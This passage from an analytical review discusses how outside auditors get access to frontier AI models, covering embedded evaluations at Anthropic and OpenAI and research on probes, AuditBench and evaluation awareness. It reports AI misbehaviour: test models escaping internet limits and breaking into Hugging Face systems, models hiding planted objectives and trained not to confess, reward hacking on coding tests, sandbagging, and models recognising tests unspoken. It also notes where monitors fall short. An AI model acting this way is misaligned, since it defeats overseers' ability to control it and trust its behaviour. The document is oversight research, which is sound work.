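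*Model access for third-parties* uses the word more broadly. There, "model access parity" means a small gap between the models that a frontier company's employees can use and those available to outsiders, including safety researchers who want AI to do some of their work. The aim is to give more people access to the best models, which an ordinary API could do.

### Nobody has specified the calls

None of these proposals specifies the calls an auditor's program would send or the format of the data it would receive. They list abilities, such as "access to activations", and leave the engineering to others. Apollo Research expects the research community to work out the technical details. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop access standards with companies, including for activations. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts,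 with support from Google, to map the risks of six types of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They call for common language and access tiers.

The toy network from earlier shows why "access to activations" is too vague to be a specification. Its second hidden value is h2 = max(0, x − 1). For inputs 0.25 and 1, x − 1 is −0.75 and 0, but h2 is zero for both. Two auditors could therefore both truthfully say that they had access to the activation, even if only one of them read the number before the max function and could tell the inputs apart.

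A usable specification would have to include the layer, the point within the layer, the token and the number format for every value it exposes. For changes to these values, it would have to specify whether a vector applies to one token or to all of them, and whether the change lasts for the rest of the reply. It would also have to specify whether auditors receive raw activations or only the results of calculations on them.

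The closest thing to a list of calls for such an interface comes from an online discussion of *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, a post about a remote fine-tuning service. One comment estimates that two operations on the residual stream, the list of numbers passed between layers for each token, would be enough for most interpretability work on frontier models. One would save the list and the other would add a vector to it, and access to a single layer might be enough. Together they would cover many probes and most simple steering. Another comment predicts that such functions would add a lot of complexity and might serve only a small share of research. Neither comment supports its claim with a survey of techniques.

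Restricting the interface to one layer would at least keep the data manageable. For a thousand-token prompt, one layer of Llama 3 70B produces about 8.2 million numbers, or 16 megabytes at two bytes each. Saving the outputs of all 80 layers would take about 1.3 gigabytes per prompt, and an auditor might need thousands of prompts to train a probe.

### Who would do the work

Companies may lack the staff to provide deeper access. Someone has to set up accounts, secure the system, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people with the right experience may be scarce or busy, and that longer evaluations need more supervision and may delay a release. The company may also keep changing the model during those 20 days, so evaluators could end up testing a model quite different from the one the public gets.

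They reply that common standards would reduce the time companies and evaluators spend negotiating, and that a dedicated liaison could coordinate the work, as happens in other industries. The first reply is stronger because a company that works with several evaluators could reuse the same terms and software for each. A liaison would mostly make the work more orderly, and would still have to find engineers when something breaks.

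Companies already volunteer for outside assessments, but this is weak evidence that they would find a hosted interface to internals worthwhile, because most of those assessments used queries, which are much cheaper to support. Charnock and colleagues argue that this volunteering suggests the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the costs.

Infrastructure is the harder problem. Shevlane recognised that hosting could be too expensive for smaller developers and academic groups, and suggested a shared hub that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use which functions. This could help a university laboratory, but a frontier company would be much less likely to put its most valuable weights on someone else's server.

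Frontier companies already have servers and APIs, but Bucknall and Trager warn that the security a research interface needs could slow down the commercial service. If it does, they suggest running the research interface separately, which would mean paying for more computing power. Some protective technology is also awkward to use. Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves, a type of sealed environment, still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large models.

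AI companies could build a hosted interface partly from tools they already have. Anthropic, for example, has steered its own models, which requires software for changing their activations. For a company like that, the remaining work is to make such tools safe and usable for outsiders, which is still a substantial task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can provide it, but also a gap between what is possible and what companies have put in place. The open tasks it lists include deciding what access each evaluation needs, and designing, building and integrating the systems to provide it.

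## The case for placing auditors inside the company

A hosted interface would let auditors examine a company's models, but many of the risks that concern auditors come from how the company trains and uses those models. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An auditor who read the models' activations might have learned what they were trying to do, but would have had to examine OpenAI's own systems to learn that the limits were weak.

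Apollo Research argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. A model with goals its developers didn't intend could do serious harm before release. It might tamper with the training of its successor, or start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. Its chances of success depend partly on whether the company monitors the model everywhere it is used, and on how staff respond to alarms. Outside tests are also short. Apollo Research had a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days, and could read its chain of thought on only two of them.

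A fixed interface can't cover everything auditors might ask, because its designers would have to know the questions in advance. An evaluator inside the company can notice an odd entry in a log, ask an engineer about it and design a new test the same day. Charnock and colleagues add a security argument in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the research institute GovAI published in September 2026. A company can supervise evaluators on its own premises and limit what they take away, so it can let them use systems that it would not open to remote evaluators.

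### What evaluators have found from inside

METR ran the first embedded assessment of a frontier company in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An auditor who could only send prompts to a model could not have tested those systems.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was more limited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI for six days. According to Charnock and colleagues, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Outside auditors can normally query the model, so in that respect these evaluators had less access despite working inside the company.

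These cases are stronger evidence for giving auditors access to a company's systems than for placing them in its offices, because a team with the same logs and tools might have found the same gaps remotely. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded evaluators could work remotely, as some employees do, but they expect on-site work to provide more context, quicker contact with staff and tighter security.

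### GovAI's design

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, model alignment | All of these, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of these |
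| How long do they stay? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When do they assess? | At the company's choice, periodically, after events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Settle all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
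| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body or a government | A senior employee, then the board or another oversight body, and eventually government if they fail to act |

The most important detail for model internals is whose access evaluators should match. Charnock and colleagues name employees who do similar risk assessments and senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. Risk staff might only send prompts, so matching the alignment researchers' access is more likely to give evaluators activations. Evaluators could also ask for anything else they needed, and the company would have to give a specific reason for refusing.

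The design also carries risks for companies, because evaluators on site may see trade secrets by accident or uncover something that damages the company's reputation or exposes it to legal action. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators and keeping them away from unrelated work. They point out that nuclear power, banking and meat production already use on-site inspection, though inspectors there usually have legal powers that AI evaluators lack.

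### Apollo's design

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* begins with the parts of a company that evaluators should examine. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) begins with the company's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. Each calls for different evidence:

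- **Training did not encourage subversion.** Evaluators would need the training data, the rewards and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.
- **Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion.** Evaluators would need the model, and preferably its activations, in case it recognises the tests.
- **No model has attempted subversion during internal use.** Evaluators would need records of what the company's agents did and which alarms they set off.
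- **The company would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.** Evaluators would need the chain of thought and the monitors that check it.

A hosted interface to a finished model would help most with the claim about tests. It would help little with the claims about training and internal use, which depend on the company's records. Even an evaluator with all the records could only disprove the claim that no model had ever attempted subversion, not prove it, because the company might have failed to record an attempt.

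Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### What Anthropic has granted

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to see the material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

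The team's six members have company laptops and office space. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes their tools as roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR's remit covers Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to an ongoing arrangement.

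Whether METR can read or change activations depends on what those risk teams use. Anthropic has steered its own models in tests, so equal access could include both reading and changing them. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Redacting architecture details could affect work on internals, because a finding about activations may have to identify a layer or component. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

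Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI has granted

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 divide the work among four organisations. OpenAI lets them publish independently, but can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Evaluator | Team and length | Scope | Access to internals | Publication |
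|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Subversion in training, tests and internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect it | None listed | Two reports |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Analysis of internals | Findings as the work progresses |
| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitors | None listed | OpenAI's general terms |
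| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | None listed | One report, on released models only |

"None listed" may understate the access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's general description, which includes model checkpoints and source code. An evaluator who can run code on a checkpoint can read its activations and compute gradients, but one who can only sample text from it has only query access to an unreleased model. OpenAI promises METR "sampling" of checkpoints, along with transcripts and monitoring records. Apollo Research gets selected checkpoints and training data, plus tools and computing power for its own tests, which might or might not include work on internals.

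Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gives the fullest account of the terms of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It has access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, along with their raw chain of thought and many transcripts from training and tests. Transluce can use some of its own tools and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

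These publication terms are better than OpenAI's earlier ones. The contracts that OpenAI published in 2025 required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything. Transluce now has editorial control, subject to redactions. It still can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, which is a serious restriction because the argument for embedding rests largely on the dangers of internal use. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will at least see them.

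### Goodfire's access and commercial ties

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced role centres on model internals, which its researchers will study using its own software platform. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes similar work with probes that detect when a model is exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Goodfire has also traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples, according to Ai2, a research institute that had opened its whole post-training process. To repeat that at OpenAI, Goodfire would need training data as well as activations.

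Permission to analyse a model's internals implies permission to read its activations. OpenAI's description leaves open whether Goodfire may also patch or steer those activations, or retrain a model to test an explanation. Without such permission, Goodfire could find a pattern that accompanies cheating but would struggle to show that the pattern causes the cheating.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire sells its platform, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company, which Anthropic had already backed. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that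 Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the talks also covered a possible partnership.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies, and for no frontier company to own or govern them. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire doesn't by itself amount to ownership or control, but Goodfire should disclose it when assessing one of Anthropic's rivals. If OpenAI is also a paying customer for the platform, the arrangement probably fails the commercial condition.

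An audit should tell outsiders whether a company's claims are true, but Goodfire, the only evaluator with a stated role in reading the internals of OpenAI's models, will mainly inform OpenAI. Its work may well make those models safer, and its refusal of a takeover is some evidence that it values its independence.

### The pilot and Altman's pledge

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the pilot falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the evaluators seem free to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can speak freely only with staff on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, it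 must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell its evaluators unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would learn that information was missing but not what it was. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research's paper, describes this right to discuss the restrictions on Apollo Research as an essential part of the deal.

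OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can also ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was opening "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Even if that is true, access to some tools is not what Altman promised. Transluce, one of the four, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

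Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and chose credible partners. But he worries that OpenAI now says the programme meets its commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement among AI companies to work with outside evaluators, and doesn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. The next stage, which Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin in early 2027, will be a better test because the assessment is meant to be more complete, with broader and deeper access.

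### Access is not evidence

Even full employee access would not guarantee a useful audit, because an evaluator may see a great deal and still be unable to establish whether a model is safe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

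In a risk report, Anthropic drew on a survey of people's use of its models to argue about the risks of AI research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the survey framed its questions. More access to the company would not have fixed these flaws in the survey.

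Apollo Research's design partly answers this objection, because evaluators who start with a specific claim can decide what evidence would count against it. The design works less well when the company can redact that evidence. Under the OpenAI pilot, Apollo Research may have to publish a conclusion without the supporting material, so readers would have to rely on Apollo's judgement and independence.

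In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks that independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

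METR's public criticism of the risk report is good evidence against the suspicion that METR would protect Anthropic. METR said the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access. The concern about authority remains, because a company that tolerated one critical review could still end the arrangement after a more damaging one. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want protection against retaliation, including funding that continues when a company dislikes the findings. For now, payment policies vary. Apollo Research generally asks for market rates but refuses any payment that depends on the result, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

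### A few insiders in place of many outsiders

Another worry is that companies will admit a few trusted evaluators and then consider outside scrutiny complete. Six people at Anthropic can't replace the many more researchers who might each try a different test. Companies also choose whom to admit, so evaluators whose methods they dislike may never get in.

Supporters of embedding share this concern. The letter's signatories call embedding a complement to wider access for independent researchers, and want each company to admit several organisations and let them disagree in public. Transluce likewise says embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of oversight. But these statements don't bind the companies, and embedding could still draw skilled people away from outside research. Charnock and colleagues suggest "cooling-off periods" to protect trade secrets. If these stopped evaluators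 from moving straight to a rival company, they would also make it harder for the same people to compare the two companies.

### What a common interface would add

Embedded staff would still benefit from a common interface. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but with each company's own tools. Suppose it found that turning down one model's awareness of being tested raised its rate of bad behaviour from 2% to 6%, but the same experiment had no effect on the other company's model. The models might differ, or one company's tool might have applied a much weaker change at the same setting. With a shared definition of the operation and its strength, METR could rule out the tools as the cause.

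METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report* as a single exercise across several companies that it could repeat periodically. A common interface would let METR run the same tests of model internals at each company, and rerun them after a company replaced its software or METR changed its team. Interviews and inspections of company practice would still be harder to standardise. Transluce will at least record the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' working terms.

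Others could check the work too. An embedded evaluator could publish the code for a test without revealing the activations it produced. Transluce could then run METR's test at OpenAI, and a university group without inside access could try it on an openly published model.

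## What reading activations adds to an audit

A common interface to activations is worth building only if auditors can use it to find problems they would miss with queries. Researchers have tested this by training probes, giving AI agents different tools for finding hidden behaviours, and training models to describe activations in words. Activations helped a great deal in some of these experiments and not at all in others.

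### How to train and score a probe

The simplest probe needs only labelled examples and averaging. A researcher runs the model on two sets of text, such as lies and honest replies, and records the activations at one layer. Subtracting the honest average from the lying average gives a list of numbers called a direction. To score a new reply, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. A high score means the reply resembles the lies.

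In the toy network, suppose input 3, with hidden values (6, 2), has the property of interest and input 1, with hidden values (2, 0), does not. The direction is (4, 2), so input 3 scores 4 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 28 and input 1 scores 8. With a threshold of 18, halfway between the two scores, the probe would flag input 2.5, whose hidden values (5, 1.5) score 23.

Researchers test a probe on examples that weren't in its training data, and usually report its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. If two lies score 9 and 5, and two honest replies score 6 and 2, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

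Even a probe with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.98, and its scores for lies and its scores for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 1% of honest replies would catch about 72% of lies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, 100,000 replies would produce about 72 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The probe would help an auditor decide which replies to read, but an alarm would be weak evidence of a lie.

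### Fairness and swapped answers

Goyal and colleagues measured how an audit's accuracy changes with the level of access, the number of queries and computing power, which they represented by probe size. Their probes were small neural networks that gained a new block at each level of access, while the earlier blocks stayed fixed. They ran every combination 64 times. Their contour charts show the best run on the test data, so those scores are somewhat optimistic.

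In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With moderately large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so reading the internals adds little.

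Computing power helps in this task partly because of how the probe is designed. With 100 queries, each probe took in 5,450 numbers, and the smallest probes had only one unit per layer to process them. An auditor could instead subtract one group's average prediction from the other's, which takes almost no computing power.

Access mattered much more for catching swapped answers. In this task, a dishonest developer answers some queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen because it is similar but gets the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. With predictions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Averaged over the amounts of data and probe sizes, adding the logit raised it by 0.08, the last hidden layer by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The resulting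 average of about 0.69 is well short of reliable detection. With this added access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model.

The first hidden layer probably helps because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose, so the probe can detect when those details don't match the query. But access to activations adds less when the developer cheats crudely. When the researchers swapped in the nearest input with the opposite prediction, that input's logit was usually close to zero, and logits alone gave near-perfect detection. A more determined developer could fabricate the activations too, so an auditor may need proof that they are real.

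### Lies the probe has seen and lies it hasn't

The lie task used four openly published language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Each labeled statements true or false, with instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and mislabeled a statement it otherwise labeled correctly. The probe received the statement and the reply, but not the instructions.

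On average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the AUROC was 0.90. With one hidden layer, it was 0.92 from 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

The benefit of full access varied between models. Probes that used only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access added more for Mistral (0.21) than for Gemma (0.08). Mistral was also the only model for which deeper layers kept helping and extra data could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers.

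These figures probably overstate what activations would add to a competent audit, because the text-only probe received only compressed counts of the tokens in the statement and reply. It could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". An auditor could give the full text to a capable language model, which would often correctly classify the statement as true or false. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which probes only weakly outperformed detectors without access to internals.

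The probes did much worse on kinds of lie missing from their training. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions, changing the answer the model gives under neutral conditions, and contradicting the model's established description of itself. For the changed answers, the AUROC was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Log-probabilities worked best on these lies, and adding hidden layers made the results slightly worse, although it generally helped with the other kinds. Training on more than about 560 transcripts also tended to make probes with hidden layers worse at detecting new lies.

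One plausible explanation for the drop is that the probes learned partly to detect the instruction to deceive, which can affect the activations even though it is not part of the probes' input. On Llama, the drop was smallest for the false self-descriptions, where the model may also have instructions to lie. An auditor looking for deception that nobody asked for is unlikely to have labelled examples of it, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to what these probes would achieve in practice.

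### AuditBench

Auditors often have to find a problem nobody has described to them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and others cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code.

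The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which also penalised confessions. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

Every set included ordinary chat. Three query tools let the agent write the opening words of the model's reply (prefilling), have the model continue text without any chat format, or have the model write the user's next message. In the "scaffolded" versions of these tools, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results.

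The agent could also use several tools that depend on activations. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features that people can label, such as "AI regulation". The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into predictions of the next token. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Two steering tools changed the model's activations to make it more honest or more likely to confess.

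| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three tools, without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools that used activations helped most with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. For these, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the same tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

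Sheshadri and colleagues found that useful evidence often didn't help the agent. On a model that cheated at programming, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. The agent also neglected good query tools, never using the basic text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Scaffolding solved this by writing and running the prompts for the agent.

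The comparison favoured the best query tools because they came with a second model that could tailor prompts to the agent's hints, while the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle used activations from 50 generic prompts. The way the researchers planted the behaviours also favoured text continuation. Text continuation did best on models trained on documents, where success reached 86.6%, perhaps because such models readily produce more text like their training documents.

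Activation tools helped to find some behaviours but not others. One model criticised proposed AI regulation. The agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle, but also in 15 with scaffolded prefilling, which does not read activations. Other models gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. No activation tool helped to find this, but when the models had to write the user's message, they invented users from Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

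AuditBench is good evidence that auditors should get better query tools before anyone assumes that auditors need activations. It is weaker evidence about how useful activations could be, because it used a fairly weak agent that often failed to follow up on the tools' results.

### The hidden-objective game

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

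*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model of this kind works. The model's training documents included reports of a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

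The game doesn't show that the winning teams succeeded because they could read activations, since they had the training data as well as the weights. A team could have found the fictional study by searching the data for "reward model", without reading any activations.

Later work makes this explanation more likely. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) gave the same challenge to an AI agent. The agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained on text that left out the fictional study. In the 2026 experiment, agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the study, did better than agents with all the training data. The agents with all the data mostly searched the later part, where they expected to find the cause. A tool for reading activations did not help the agents that searched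 only the early data.

### Turning activations into words

That tool was a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation (here, the whole list of numbers for one token at one layer) into a short description. The reconstructor then tries to recover the activation from the description alone.

Both models start as copies of the model under investigation. They first learn from summaries of ordinary text written by another model, because without this step the verbaliser writes nonsense. Training then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor get closer to the original. If *h* is the original list and *r* the reconstruction, the researchers measure success as:

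1 − (average of |*h* − *r*|²) / (average of |*h* − mean of *h*|²)

The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. This suggests the descriptions carry a lot of information about the activations, but training never checks whether an individual sentence is true. One description of a couplet about a carrot quoted a nonexistent line about a white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

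The autoencoder did help on the hidden-objective model when agents had no training data to search. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs with the tool and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is evidence that activations can reveal something an auditor would otherwise miss, although agents with the tool still failed in at least 85% of runs. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from internals, which earlier rules undervalued.

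An outside auditor would struggle to use this method through a simple interface. Building the autoencoder requires two trainable copies of the model. For Gemma 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Reading one activation then takes about 500 tokens of output, so the researchers consider it impractical to read the activation at every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A company could train the autoencoder and let auditors use it, but the auditors would depend on the company's tool.

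### Tests that models recognise

Auditors can also use probes to look for evaluation awareness. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple direction probes on Llama 3.3 70B. One compared the model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to questions about whether it was in a test. On a separate set of prompts, this probe distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. The researchers chose the best layer using these same test prompts, so the probe's score is somewhat inflated.

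In four deception tests, the probe labelled between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like. But it labelled some real users' maths questions the same way because they resembled benchmark problems. The probe may therefore detect the style of a prompt, and the model may not act on that information.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for unspoken awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested but does not mention this in its reasoning or reply. The researchers first removed transcripts in which the scenario openly mentioned testing or monitoring. They then applied a verbaliser to the activations at the colon after "Assistant" at the start of each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming reply. An AI grader searched the verbaliser's output for descriptions such as "this appears to be a simulated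 AI safety evaluation", and another check looked for awareness in the model's own words.

The model showed only unspoken awareness in 6.5% of turns, only spoken awareness in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. Another 9.4% were too ambiguous to classify, so the true share of unspoken awareness could be considerably higher or lower. In real use inside Anthropic, the verbaliser found it in seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%.

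Anthropic's second method was a probe that compared prompts describing a test with prompts describing the same situation without calling it a test. Its results were noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's. Anthropic was more confident about the cases both methods flagged, but the overall 6.5% figure comes from the verbaliser alone.

In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would do something destructive while coding, natural language autoencoders indicated that the model recognised it was being tested 16% of the time, although its output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% for conversations with Claude users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

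The 16% and 6.5% measure different things. For Opus 4.6, the researchers read 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them showed awareness. If the tool wrongly flagged 0.1% of tokens, this rule would flag about 5% of transcripts. Random sampling can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the tool found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

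Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that the measure changes as expected. It generally fell when they made test prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and fell when they steered it away. They recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

### Does an auditor need the activations?

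Apollo Research cites the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 figures in arguing that auditors should get activations by default. Together, the figures are good evidence that reading a model's chain of thought can miss signs of evaluation awareness. But both depend on verbalisers, so they don't independently confirm each other.

An argument that auditors need activations should also show that the signal changes what an audit concludes. In the Mythos Preview scenarios with particularly high unspoken awareness of being tested, Anthropic saw no obvious difference in how well the model behaved. But the model might have behaved worse if it had believed those scenarios were real. Steering against the awareness tests that possibility more directly, and in an early version of the model it modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour.

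Auditors might also get the same information more easily by asking the model afterwards whether the conversation looked like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but point out that the model could lie or notice clues it had missed the first time. Activations can mislead auditors too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blinded game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which probes correctly flagged a model that was hiding its abilities but also raised false alarms about harmless models.

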